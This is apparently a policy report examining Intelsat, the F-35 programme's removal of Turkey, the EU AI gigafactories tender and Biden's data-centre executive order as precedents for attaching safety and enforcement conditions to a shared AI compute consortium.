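By the mid-1990s Intelsat had assets of $3.3 billion, but the OECD listed the private companies PanAmSat, Columbia and Orion among Intelsat's competitors, as well as regional and domestic systems. Fibre-optic cables had also become better than satellites for carrying telephone calls between fixed points. Intelsat could not use Article XIV(d) against the cables, because the clause covered only satellite systems.

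Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and its rule on equal charges required it to lower them in poor countries too. In 1997 most of the world's major trading nations made binding commitments to open their telecommunications markets (FCC 1997). With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support a shared network for the sake of its influence abroad.

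American law then set terms for Intelsat's privatisation. One licensing criterion in *47 USC 763a*, as published by OpenJurist, was that technical coordination of satellites must not impair competition. Coordination had to follow the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, instead of Article XIV(d), which the United States had once tried to use to keep competitors out. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat in 2006.

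The Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat in 2025. A small treaty body, ITSO, still exists to oversee the public service commitments from Intelsat's privatisation, but it owns no satellites and has little it could withhold from SES. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) proposes that SES "should be strongly encouraged" to sign a cooperation agreement with ITSO.

### Would rivals join, and would they stay?

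Forethought takes early Intelsat as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together under American leadership. Membership grew from 14 countries in 1964 to 68 in 1969 and 109 by the mid-1980s. China joined in 1977, eight months after Taiwan left. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 set up a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

Most of the early members were American allies that had industrial ambitions of their own but no satellites as good as the American ones. They accepted a junior role because the service was valuable and they would soon have a chance to renegotiate. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that weaker competitors will join a body led by one state when their alternatives are poor. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a safety condition, because Intelsat never asked a member to give up a technology it could build.

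American support was important to Intelsat's monopoly. The United States first helped to discourage other systems and later approved several American ones, and Intelsat could not stop it. But European countries had won approval for a regional system in 1979, five years before Reagan's decision, and the United States could hardly have prevented cables from taking much of the telephone traffic. The monopoly probably needed both a leading member that wanted to keep it and a technology that others could not easily replace.

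A compute consortium might lose both. Its leading government could decide that a domestic company should have its own cluster, or developers could learn to train good models on smaller sites outside the consortium's control. A binding rule on rival facilities, under which someone other than the leading member judged each case, would protect better than Article XIV(d) did against the government changing its mind. It would not help much against a cheaper way to train models outside the consortium.

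## The F-35 programme: removing a member over a security condition

Intelsat was never likely to expel the United States, its largest member. In the F-35 fighter programme, the United States itself removed a member, Turkey, in July 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. American auditors later recorded much of the cost.

### What partners paid and what they got

The F-35 is a stealth aircraft, which radar has difficulty detecting. The US Defense Department started the programme in 2001, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and eight allies paid to join the development phase. A Pentagon official described three levels of membership in a 2002 briefing reported by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Britain, at level 1, contributed $2 billion, helped choose the contractor and had staff in the project office. Italy and the Netherlands joined at level 2, which cost between $800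 million and $1 billion. Level 3 cost about $150 million, although Turkey paid $175 million according to a list from the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program.

Even as a level 3 partner, Turkey could comment on the design and place representatives in the programme office, and its companies could develop and supply parts (Lockheed Martin's *Turkey Joins F-35 JSF Development Effort* (2002)). Partners could also decline to share any future cost increases, as GAO pointed out in 2003. The United States therefore carried most of the financial risk, and it kept control of the most sensitive technology. In 2006 Britain worried that it would not receive the stealth and avionics technology it needed to maintain and modify its own aircraft, according to Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006).

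The partnership rests on memoranda of understanding between defence ministries, one for each phase (Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*). The partners also had a joint Executive Steering Board. Its *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008), which changed the number of aircraft that members planned to buy, named nine governments, including Turkey. But the F-35 Joint Program Office, which carries out the production agreement, represents the US government.

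Airbus gave each country work roughly in proportion to its government's loans, but F-35 suppliers had to compete, and the contractors chose them on "best value" (Air Force Print News' *DOD, U.K. sign next stage JSF agreement* (2006)). A Canadian official testified that the agreement did not let governments impose offsets, which are demands that a foreign seller place work with local companies (openparliament.ca). By 2004, American firms had won 73.9% of the $14 billion in development subcontracts counted by GAO. Firms in the eight partner countries had won 25.8%, or $3.6 billion, which was less than Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey alone had promised to contribute. Membership was still valuable to industry, because firms in all other countries had won only 0.3%.

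Turkey signed the production agreement in January 2007. Its companies could then compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years, according to DefenceTalk's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2007). Turkey also planned to buy about 100 F-35s, so by 2019 it was a partner, a large customer and a supplier.

### The S-400 and the warnings

In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian system of radars and anti-aircraft missiles, for about $2.5 billion (Manuel (2026), in *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer*). American officials feared that the S-400's radars would collect data on nearby F-35s, which Russia would use to learn how to detect them. Turkey was going to fly, repair and make parts for F-35s, so the S-400 could have had many chances to observe the aircraft.

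According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019), the United States had repeatedly offered to move Turkey to the front of the queue for Patriot, an American air defence system, as an alternative. On 6 June 2019 the acting Defense Secretary, Patrick Shanahan, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that Turkish pilots would have to leave their American training by 31 July if the purchase went ahead (Host, in *US outlines plan for unwinding Turkey F-35 participation*). The next day Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told reporters that "none of the steps we are taking are irreversible" and that Turkey could stay if it stopped the purchase (Department of Defense, 2019).

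Turkey began receiving the S-400 in July. On 17 July the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme and gave Turkish staff until the end of the month to leave. Twenty of them worked in the Joint Program Office, according to Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019).

### Was the removal fair?

Turkey objected to both the reason and the procedure. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the removal a unilateral step against the spirit of the alliance and unfair to a main partner. It also called the claim that the S-400 would endanger the F-35 baseless. Turkey had proposed a working group with NATO to study the problem, and the ministry took the lack of an answer as evidence of American prejudice. Turkey still describes the removal as "unjust and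 illegal" (Daily Sabah's *Türkiye eyes lifting US CAATSA sanctions before midterms* (2026)).

The United States answered that no procedure could make the two systems compatible. The White House said that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform" and that the Patriot offers gave Turkey another way to defend its airspace.

Turkey had a reasonable complaint about procedure. The United States set the condition, decided that Turkey had broken it and imposed the penalty, while no neutral body examined the technical claim or ruled on the legal one. On the substance, the American position was stronger. If Russia had learned to detect the F-35, nobody could have undone the damage, and every country that flew the aircraft would have been worse off. A working group could have estimated the danger more precisely, but delivering aircraft while it deliberated would have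 been risky. A compute consortium could address both concerns by suspending a member's access at once and giving an independent panel a few weeks to decide whether to restore it.

### What it cost to remove Turkey

Lord expected the United States to spend $500–600 million on one-off engineering to move production out of Turkey by March 2020. She estimated that Turkish industry would lose about $9 billion over the life of the programme. She said Turkey made about 900 parts, but auditors later counted 1,005 in the airframe and engine, some of which had only one supplier.

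GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) explains why the move took longer than planned. The Pentagon told the programme to stop placing orders in Turkey after March 2020, but let it keep accepting parts until the fourteenth production lot was finished, with deliveries scheduled through 2022. A sudden stop would have delayed aircraft and raised costs. By December 2019 the programme had found another source for every part, but about 15 parts were not yet being made at the required rate. Lockheed Martin said it would take more than a year to get new suppliers ready, partly because they had to pass tests first.

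A year later, the new suppliers had qualified to make 95% of the airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). The programme then estimated the cost of setting them up at $108 million, far below Lord's figure. The two estimates may not cover the same work, and the programme had not yet negotiated with the suppliers. Even the higher figure was tiny beside the total cost of acquiring the aircraft, which the auditors put at more than $428 billion in 2020:

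$600 million ÷ $428 billion ≈ 0.14%

The true cost was probably higher, because neither estimate includes any increase in the price of the parts. Lockheed Martin also lost a customer for up to 100 aircraft, worth roughly $8 billion at its target price of $80 million each, though it expected to find other buyers, the Washington Examiner reported. On Lord's figures, Turkey stood to lose at least 15 times as much work as the Americans would spend on replacing it. (The $9 billion was revenue, however, and Turkish companies would have kept only part of it as profit.)

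Some in Congress thought the Pentagon was moving too slowly. In March 2021 the Office of Senator Lankford (2021) published a letter to the Defense Secretary arguing that $108 million was well within what Congress had already provided. The funding argument was fair, but new parts still had to be tested before they went into a fighter.

Turkey's aircraft never left the United States. Lockheed Martin had delivered the first ones for training, and the programme refused to send them, or anything else Turkey had paid for, to Turkey. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), six were still in American storage in 2026, and the United States apparently still held the $1.4 billion that Turkey had paid. Members that left SEMATECH kept everything their engineers had learned. Turkish companies likewise kept their experience of making F-35 parts, but Turkey did not get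 the aircraft.

### Sanctions and a possible return

In December 2019 Congress prohibited the transfer of F-35s to Turkey. The executive branch can waive the ban 90 days after certifying three things:

- Turkey no longer has the S-400, or any equipment or personnel associated with it.
- It has given credible assurances that it will not accept the system again.
- Since July 2019 it has not acquired other Russian equipment that would increase the risk to the F-35.

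A year later the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency under a separate law on dealings with Russia's arms industry. The sanctions also hurt Turkey outside the F-35 programme. Its foreign minister reportedly said in 2025 that they had obstructed purchases of about $20 billion in spare parts for its older F-16 fighters.

Turkey kept the Russian S-400 and looked for other aircraft. It agreed to buy 20 new Eurofighter Typhoons and is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which currently depends on American engines. Removing Turkey protected the F-35 from the risk there, but for seven years neither the removal nor the sanctions made Turkey give up the S-400.

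President Trump wanted to settle the dispute, and at a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026 he promised to lift the sanctions and said he would consider selling Turkey the aircraft. Two weeks later the State Department told Congress that Turkey "has not yet met these conditions" (The Jerusalem Post's *State Dept. letter, Turkey does not meet legal requirements to receive F-35*). In October Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated that no sale could go ahead until Turkey met the conditions, while Turkish officials negotiated over the six stored aircraft, Manuel reported.

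On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400 and that the United States would supply the F-35s. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was more cautious, saying Trump could decide once the S-400s had gone to another country. Turkey wants its original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. Neither Trump nor Hegseth named the country that would take the missiles. Some reports mention the United Arab Emirates, while Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied any interest (Satam 2026, *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*). A resale might need Russia's approval. The Emirates also want the F-35, so sending the S-400 there could create the same security problem.

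Turkey's return has also become harder for reasons unrelated to the S-400. Israel, which flies the F-35, and Greece, which expects to receive it from 2028, have both told American officials they worry about Turkey getting it too. An AI developer that lost its place in a compute consortium might face similar opposition from competitors even after correcting the original breach, because they would benefit from its absence.

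### Why the United States could enforce the condition

The United States controlled the technology, the programme office and the place where Turkey's aircraft were kept, so it did not need Turkey's agreement to remove Turkey from the programme. Britain, by contrast, could not safely leave Concorde without France's agreement. The United States also acted before it had handed over any aircraft. If it had acted after the handover, it would have had to persuade Turkey to return them or try to disable them by withholding spare parts and software.

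The United States did not need inspectors to establish the breach, because Turkey bought the S-400 openly and disputed only whether it was dangerous. Removing Turkey also did not threaten the programme, which could get the parts from other companies and withstand the loss of one customer. The competitive supply contracts probably helped. If Turkey had been guaranteed a fixed share of the work, the partners might have needed to renegotiate everyone's share before replacing it.

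The 2019 law has helped to keep the condition in force. The Trump administration could not release Turkey by renegotiating a contract, as it had released Intel. The executive branch still decides what to certify, and "credible assurances" leaves plenty of room for judgment, but it would be much harder to misrepresent whether Turkey still has the missiles.

### Would this work on shared compute?

A compute consortium could disconnect a developer faster than the F-35 programme could replace a parts supplier. It would need to act quickly, because a training run like Grok 4's, estimated at about 145 days, would fit inside a five-month notice period. But the consortium would have less control over the technology than the United States had over the F-35. Although it would own the machines, the developer would know how to train the model and might already have copied partly trained weights to another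 site. Keeping those weights inside the facility until the developer had met its conditions would be the closest equivalent to keeping Turkey's jets in the United States. Even then, a developer with enough money and another cloud provider could start again.

Some breaches would be as obvious as Turkey's purchase of the S-400. If a developer published its weights or refused to admit an inspector, the consortium would soon know. It could much more easily miss a developer that trained a model to do well on a safety test, or an employee who secretly copied the weights.

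The cost of removing a member would depend on how many members there were and how scarce chips were. If four developers split a consortium's costs equally, expelling one would cut its income by a quarter until it found a replacement. During a shortage like that of 2026, another developer might take over the capacity within weeks. In a weaker market, the consortium's lenders would have good reason to object unless the government had promised to buy the unused capacity. The decision would be even harder if the offending member also operated the data centre or supplied its chips. The consortium could prepare by qualifying a second operator or supplier at the start, which the F-35 programme had not done for some of its Turkish parts.

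## The European AI gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories will be very large data centres that private consortia build and run, with public bodies as long-term customers. No single government will control them as tightly as the United States controls the F-35 programme. The EU opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. The terms of the call show what public buyers have asked for in return for supporting shared AI facilities.

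The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is running the competition. The EU and participating countries use it to buy and share supercomputers. A consultation in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. EuroHPC now plans up to seven gigafactories in at least seven countries. It expects the public purchases to attract more than €20 billion of private investment, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

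### Two sizes of site

The tender specifications, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), divide the sites into two lots:

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
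| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Power for computing, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

EuroHPC converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents with a published formula based on its speed and memory bandwidth. One of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips counts as 7.27 H100s, so a large site could reach its final minimum with fewer than 14,000 of them. The programme's most powerful AI supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium gigafactory would therefore open with roughly JUPITER's capacity and later triple it.

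At the minimum size, even an expanded large site would have only about a seventh of the capacity that Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has today. The winners will have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, and private sites will keep growing in the meantime. Frontier developers will probably have better options, so the threat of losing access to a gigafactory would not worry them much. European start-ups, universities and public bodies have fewer alternatives, so conditions on access would affect them more.

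### What the public pays

Public bodies will buy computing time, while the consortium pays for the building, the machines and the running costs. In answers to questions before the call, EuroHPC JU described an option for governments to pay part of the equipment cost upfront. The final call instead provides for periodic payments over five years, starting when the site is ready. The public buyers therefore keep more leverage than they would have had after an upfront grant.

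The EU's payment also cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks and their cooling but not the building. For a large site in the first phase:

EU payment = the smaller of €200 million and 17% × equipment cost

A consortium that spent €1 billion on equipment would get €170 million from the EU, and it would need to spend about €1.18 billion to get the full €200 million. National governments must at least match the EU's share, so the two together could cover up to 34% of the equipment cost, though much less of the whole project, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4–5 billion per site.

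Press reports gave very different totals. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) put the public offer at €10 billion, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointed out that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. The figures are compatible. The EU's maximum for both phases is:

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

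Matching national money would bring this to €10 billion. But only the first phase has firm funding, including €1 billion from the EU. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next budget, which covers 2028 to 2034.

This uncertainty makes the project riskier for investors but leaves the EU some leverage. Four fifths of its money will still be uncommitted when the first sites are under construction. The EU could ask for changes before the second phase, as DARPA did before SEMATECH's first grant. It would have less freedom than DARPA had, because the bidders will already have a framework contract covering both phases and may resist new terms.

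The public buyers will be fairly small customers. In the first phase, a medium site would receive €200 million from the EU and its host country together, or €40 million a year. Suppose they pay an average of €2 per H100-equivalent for each hour:

- hours bought = €40 million ÷ €2 = 20 million a year
- hours available = 25,000 × 8,760 = 219 million a year
- public share = 20 ÷ 219 ≈ 9%

If the site sold the rest of its capacity at the same price, its other customers would bring in about ten times as much as the public buyers. A consortium might well choose to annoy its public buyers rather than lose its largest private customer. The public contract is most valuable to the consortium earlier, when it can use the contract to show lenders five years of guaranteed income.

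The public buyers have no guarantee of getting the computing time they buy in one large block. The operator must try to provide such a block for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, but only "on a best-efforts basis". A public laboratory that wanted to train such a model would have to schedule the work around commercial customers.

The price terms are better designed for a long contract. Chips become cheaper and faster, so EuroHPC JU included a formula to update the price for the second phase:

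new price = 0.8 × old price × inflation ratio × compute price ratio + 0.2 × old price

If general prices rose 10% and the market price of compute fell by half, a price of €2 would become €1.28 without the parties having to renegotiate. A similar rule could update a compute threshold in a safety condition.

### Who runs a gigafactory

Each consortium must appoint a coordinator to lead the project and sign the contracts. The coordinator has to be a company or public body established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. EuroHPC JU defines control broadly, as decisive influence through ownership, special voting rights, seats on the board, or commercial and financial links. Including commercial links was sensible, because a cloud company that rented most of a site might have decisive influence over the site's owner without holding any of its shares.

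A hosting entity runs the machines. It must be established in an EU country, but the rule on EU control applies only to the coordinator, so a European subsidiary of a foreign company could apparently become a hosting entity if it met the security requirements. The coordinator and the hosting entity are jointly responsible for keeping the core operations under European control.

The main public check is a Public Governance Body, made up of the European Commission and the member states that fund the site. Its powers vary by subject:

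- It must approve substantial changes to the gigafactory's legal, financial or ownership structure, and significant changes to its strategic purpose. It must also approve access agreements with non-EU entities that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security.
- It monitors what types of users have access and how the operator screens them.
- It may suggest further measures to make sure that users meet the access conditions.

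The body can therefore block a sale of the gigafactory to a foreign company, but if it thinks the screening is too lax, it can only recommend improvements. Its listed powers do not include ordering the operator to disconnect an existing customer. Its power over foreign users also depends on who decides whether an agreement "might raise concerns". If the operator decides first, it can avoid the body's review of a profitable but doubtful customer by classifying the agreement as harmless.

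The arrangement separates public and private control more clearly than SEMATECH did, since the companies run the business while public officials decide on ownership and foreign access. But the Commission and the host government also want the gigafactory to succeed commercially. They will have committed political capital and public money to it, so they may be reluctant to turn away a large customer.

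### Who may use the machines

Users can come from anywhere, but the operator must screen their requests for access. The screening covers the entire site, including capacity that a large cloud company rents and resells. An American cloud company's customers, for example, would still have to pass it. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by renting the same chips through an intermediary.

Enforcing the rule will be harder. The cloud company will know who its customers are, but the gigafactory's operator may see only that the machines are in use. The operator therefore needs a contract that requires the cloud company to pass on its customers' identities and lets someone verify them. Cloud companies can object that their customers expect confidentiality. A workable compromise might be to let the companies screen their customers themselves and have an auditor check a sample of the records.

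The bigger limitation is that the screening requirements mostly concern foreign influence and user eligibility. They do not require a developer to say how large its training run will be or to submit a safety case. A well-funded European company with acceptable ownership could pass even if it planned to train a model that could help people make biological weapons and had no plan to prevent that use.

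### Data, staff and the exemption for large customers

The security conditions are similarly meant to let companies and governments put sensitive work on the machines without a foreign authority getting access to it. One concern is that foreign laws might apply to data stored in Europe. The American CLOUD Act, for example, lets US authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad. EuroHPC JU therefore requires a gigafactory to keep data from its core activities, including logs and other technical records, in the EU and under the jurisdiction of an EU country.

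Staff of the hosting entity or coordinator must also carry out critical work inside the EU. This includes running the hardware and cloud software, handling data, controlling privileged access and restoring services after a failure. The consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. It needs certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan for obtaining it. Work with possible military uses requires stronger protection, although the sites need not be able to handle classified information.

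These rules would help protect model weights from theft by reducing the number of people with access to the machines and requiring the operator to control that access. But they do not set a level of protection for weights comparable to RAND's SL3 or SL4. Customer control is also a selling point. EuroHPC wants users to be certain that their models "remain under their exclusive control", so a developer could presumably copy its finished weights to a less secure cloud.

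Large commercial customers get an important exemption. The call describes them, like the public buyers, as anchor customers. A cloud company in this position may keep "operational autonomy" over its part of the capacity, and the sovereignty conditions need not apply to the services it sells there. It could then use its own software and set its own rules on where customers' data goes. The operator must still prevent leaks from the underlying facility and apply the user screening.

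EuroHPC made the exemption because global cloud companies can fill a new site quickly, and few of them would want to rebuild their services to meet European rules for a fraction of their capacity. As a result, the conditions on data and staff will be weakest for customers that may use a large part of the machines. The number of exempt customers could also grow, because a consortium short of income will find it easier to sign one big cloud company than hundreds of small European customers. Consortia must set out a strategy for widening their customer base over time, but the call does not set a maximum share for exempt customers.

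### What the AI Act requires of developers

The call relies on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, for the safety of the models themselves. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation.

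Models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of serious harm on a large scale, carry heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a total that a new medium gigafactory could pass in less than two weeks. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not in fact pose such risks. Otherwise it must:

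- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The last duty connects the Act with gigafactories, because a developer that rents a gigafactory's machines cannot protect the building on its own. The developer would need evidence from the operator about guards, access controls and network security. An operator that could supply this evidence would be more attractive to developers, so the law may help gigafactories sell better security.

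The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, three days after the call opened. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Many companies use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use them.

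The Act's duties apply to any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. A developer that leaves a gigafactory for another cloud is therefore still bound by them unless it also gives up European customers.

However, the Act depends largely on a model reaching the European market. A developer could train a model in a gigafactory and sell it only in other countries, or use it only internally, and much of the Act might not apply. Such a model could still be stolen or misused. A condition on the compute could cover these cases because it would apply during training, before anyone knew whether or where the developer would release the model.

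### No separate test for models trained on site

Public descriptions of the programme sound more ambitious than the tender. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow European standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics. The tender specifications require each project to comply with the AI Act and EU data protection law, but neither the minimum requirements nor the award criteria include a separate safety test for models trained on site or approval for training runs above a certain size.

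The call includes tests that use well-known AI models, but these measure how fast the machines are. Bidders report how long their systems take to train a model and how many words a second they can produce with it. The closest thing to a safety requirement is that the services consortia offer to public administrations and small companies should include guardrails for AI models, tools for checking safety and ways to audit compliance with the AI Act. Evaluators give points for the quality of these tools, but customers do not have to use them on their own models.

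The underlying legislation, as the call applies it, does not fill the gap either. Article 12b of the EuroHPC Regulation covers who may join a consortium, how governments pay, who selects the winners and how public bodies oversee the sites. The amending text from the Council of the EU opens by describing the AI Act as a uniform legal framework for developing and using AI, which may explain why EuroHPC did not add its own test.

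There are reasonable arguments for leaving model safety to the AI Act. A second set of tests could duplicate the Act's, and developers might choose a cloud with less paperwork. EuroHPC's staff know more about buying supercomputers than about evaluating dangerous models. But the EU could have used the call to cover cases that the Act handles poorly, such as models for internal use, without repeating the whole law. For example, it could have required any customer planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP to submit a safety plan before starting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

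The scoring gives bidders only a small incentive to go beyond the minimum on security. In EuroHPC JU's scoring system, the final score is:

final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and services + 0.25 × price

Technical merit makes up 40% of the quality score. The item that covers cybersecurity and user screening, together with customer support, is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. Its greatest possible contribution to the final score is therefore:

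0.5 × 0.4 × 15 = 3 points out of 100

A bid must earn at least 9 of the 15 points, so a perfect bid gains only 1.2 points in the final score over one that just passes. The number of chips matters much more. A bid with the minimum number gets 2.5 points, and one that reaches the maximum in both phases gets 12.5. Other items also reward European control and data protection, so this comparison understates the total weight of security. But a consortium with money to improve its bid would usually gain more by buying chips than by improving its user screening.

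### What happens after a breach

Most of the consequences in the call concern the consortium's promise to build and run the site:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The site fails its technical audit before opening | The five years of payments do not begin |
| The consortium misses its contractual objectives | Later stages, with their public money, may not go ahead |
| An ineligible country or company gains control of a contractor | The contract may end |
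| A bidder makes a false declaration | Exclusion or a financial penalty |

In its earlier answers, EuroHPC JU also warned that failing to complete a funded project would probably lead to penalties or termination. The framework contract includes a service level agreement. EU institutions' service contracts normally allow audits, damages for delay, lower payments for poor work, suspension and termination. These remedies apply to the consortium because it is the party that signed.

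The ownership condition is the strongest of these. The coordinator must report any change of control immediately, and EU officials can check company records to see who has decisive influence. The consequence is serious, and the Public Governance Body can also refuse a change before it happens. The EU could use both powers without judging a difficult technical question, as with the condition on Turkey's S-400.

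A breach by a developer is much harder to deal with. Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company that has rented them from a gigafactory, and the developer conceals dangerous test results. The public bodies have a contract with the consortium, the consortium has one with the cloud company, and only the cloud company has one with the developer. The public bodies could get the developer's access suspended only if all three contracts had terms allowing it. Reducing payments to the consortium would punish it for a breach it might not have known about.

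The Commission could act directly against the developer under the AI Act, mostly through fines and orders concerning the model, such as an order to withdraw it from the European market. The gigafactory's operator could act faster by cutting off the developer's access to the chips during training. The call does not connect these powers, but a simple term could require operators to suspend a customer's training run when the AI Office asks them to.

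### Foreign companies and subsidies

The role of foreign companies caused arguments even before the call. In March, a letter from EAIF (2026) supported the gigafactories as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology but asked for strict limits on who could join. EAIF based this request on Article 12b(3), which requires the EU to restrict or exclude outside companies whose participation would go against its strategic interests, autonomy or security.

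Under EuroHPC's compromise, companies from many countries may join a consortium, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. Foreign members can invest, supply technology and buy capacity, but they cannot serve as the project's coordinator. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) questions whether this kind of public support will deliver the independence European leaders have promised, and describes the public money as guaranteed demand.

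The doubts are justified for the hardware because, as Stan noted, the chips will still be American. Consortia must plan for European software within four years of opening, but European chips are only an encouraged option for the second phase. The United States could therefore influence what a gigafactory does by restricting chip exports, much as it once influenced European satellite plans by controlling the rockets. Rules on where staff work and where data is stored would not protect the sites from such pressure.

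Before the call, Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, argued that the scheme looked more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional EU-funded public resource. This is partly right, because the consortium will own the machines and the public will get a minority of the computing time. But public bodies will receive a service for their money, and the evaluators will compare the prices that bidders offer. The payments contain a subsidy if public bodies pay more than an ordinary cloud provider would charge them. Ownership matters more for safety conditions than any subsidy does, because a private owner can sell most of its capacity on its own terms.

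### National money and later deadlines

Eighteen member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden, signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. At most seven projects will be chosen, so many of these states may not host one, although a project can have sites in several countries. Competition is especially strong for the large sites in Lot 2, which has only three places. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that five countries were backing plans for large sites, namely Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain.

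EuroHPC JU told governments that they would have no role in evaluating bids and should not discuss future bids with particular consortia. But a site cannot win unless its host government has firmly promised its share of the money. If that government can afford only one gigafactory, the second-best bid in the country loses even if it scores higher than every bid elsewhere. A project in several countries divides the EU's money among them mainly according to where the chips are. For a large project with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, €160 million of the €200 million would go to the first country and €40 million to the second.

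As with Airbus, tying the work to national money gives governments a reason to pay and may win a gigafactory local supporters. It also makes enforcement harder, because a government that has paid for a site on its own territory will not want the EU to suspend it. The EU's seat on the Public Governance Body may help, but the host government will have one too.

National budget procedures have already delayed the programme. The original deadline for both lots was 12 November 2026. A week before that date, EuroHPC JU announced that bidders for the medium sites would have until 4 February 2027, so that all the member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The deadline for the large sites had by then moved to 3 December. Bidders also had to resubmit their documents through new links, because EuroHPC would not consider anything already in the system.

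The deadline for the large sites has passed. EuroHPC treats the bids as confidential and will not disclose its decisions until it has written to the bidders, so outsiders may not know for some time how many consortia applied or which foreign companies joined them. It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. The number of bids will affect how strict the contract terms can be. With ten good bids for three large sites, EuroHPC could insist on strict terms, but with only three bids it might have to accept weaker terms or leave a site unbuilt.

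## Public computing for AI in the United States

The European gigafactory call does not require outside tests of the models that customers train on site. In January 2025 President Biden signed an order that would have arranged such tests at data centres on federal land. President Trump revoked the order in July, before the Energy Department had invited any bids. Besides land, the federal government offers researchers time on public supercomputers, and California has begun planning its own public computing cluster.

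### What Biden's order asked of leaseholders

Executive Order 14141 told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites to lease for "frontier AI data centers", meaning facilities able to train frontier models. Leaseholders would own what they built and pay all the costs, including a market price for the land and enough new clean power to run the site. They would aim to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. In return, federal agencies would prioritise their permits. The departments also had to choose at least one bid from a consortium of small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied.

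The text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), listed terms for the departments to put in the leases. Four of them concerned security and the models themselves:

- **Protection of weights and equipment.** Leaseholders would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The Commerce Department would select the standards through its AI Safety Institute, in consultation with defence and intelligence officials.
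- **Evaluation.** Owners and operators would sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute on joint research and evaluations, to assess whether models at the site posed national-security or other significant risks.
- **Investors.** Leaseholders would report who was financing the site and the models, and limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy Secretary objected to on security grounds.
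- **Government use.** They would help the government to assess models' security implications regularly, and where appropriate sell it access on terms no worse than the market's.

The order also required the Defense Department to write regulations within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for breaches. The Energy Department had to impose much the same rules as far as the law allowed.

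The security term was fairly strong. It applied to any weights that a company produced, used or kept at the site, or handled while working there, so it arguably still covered a model that a developer trained at the site and then copied to another data centre. A gigafactory's protections, by contrast, end when the customer takes the weights away.

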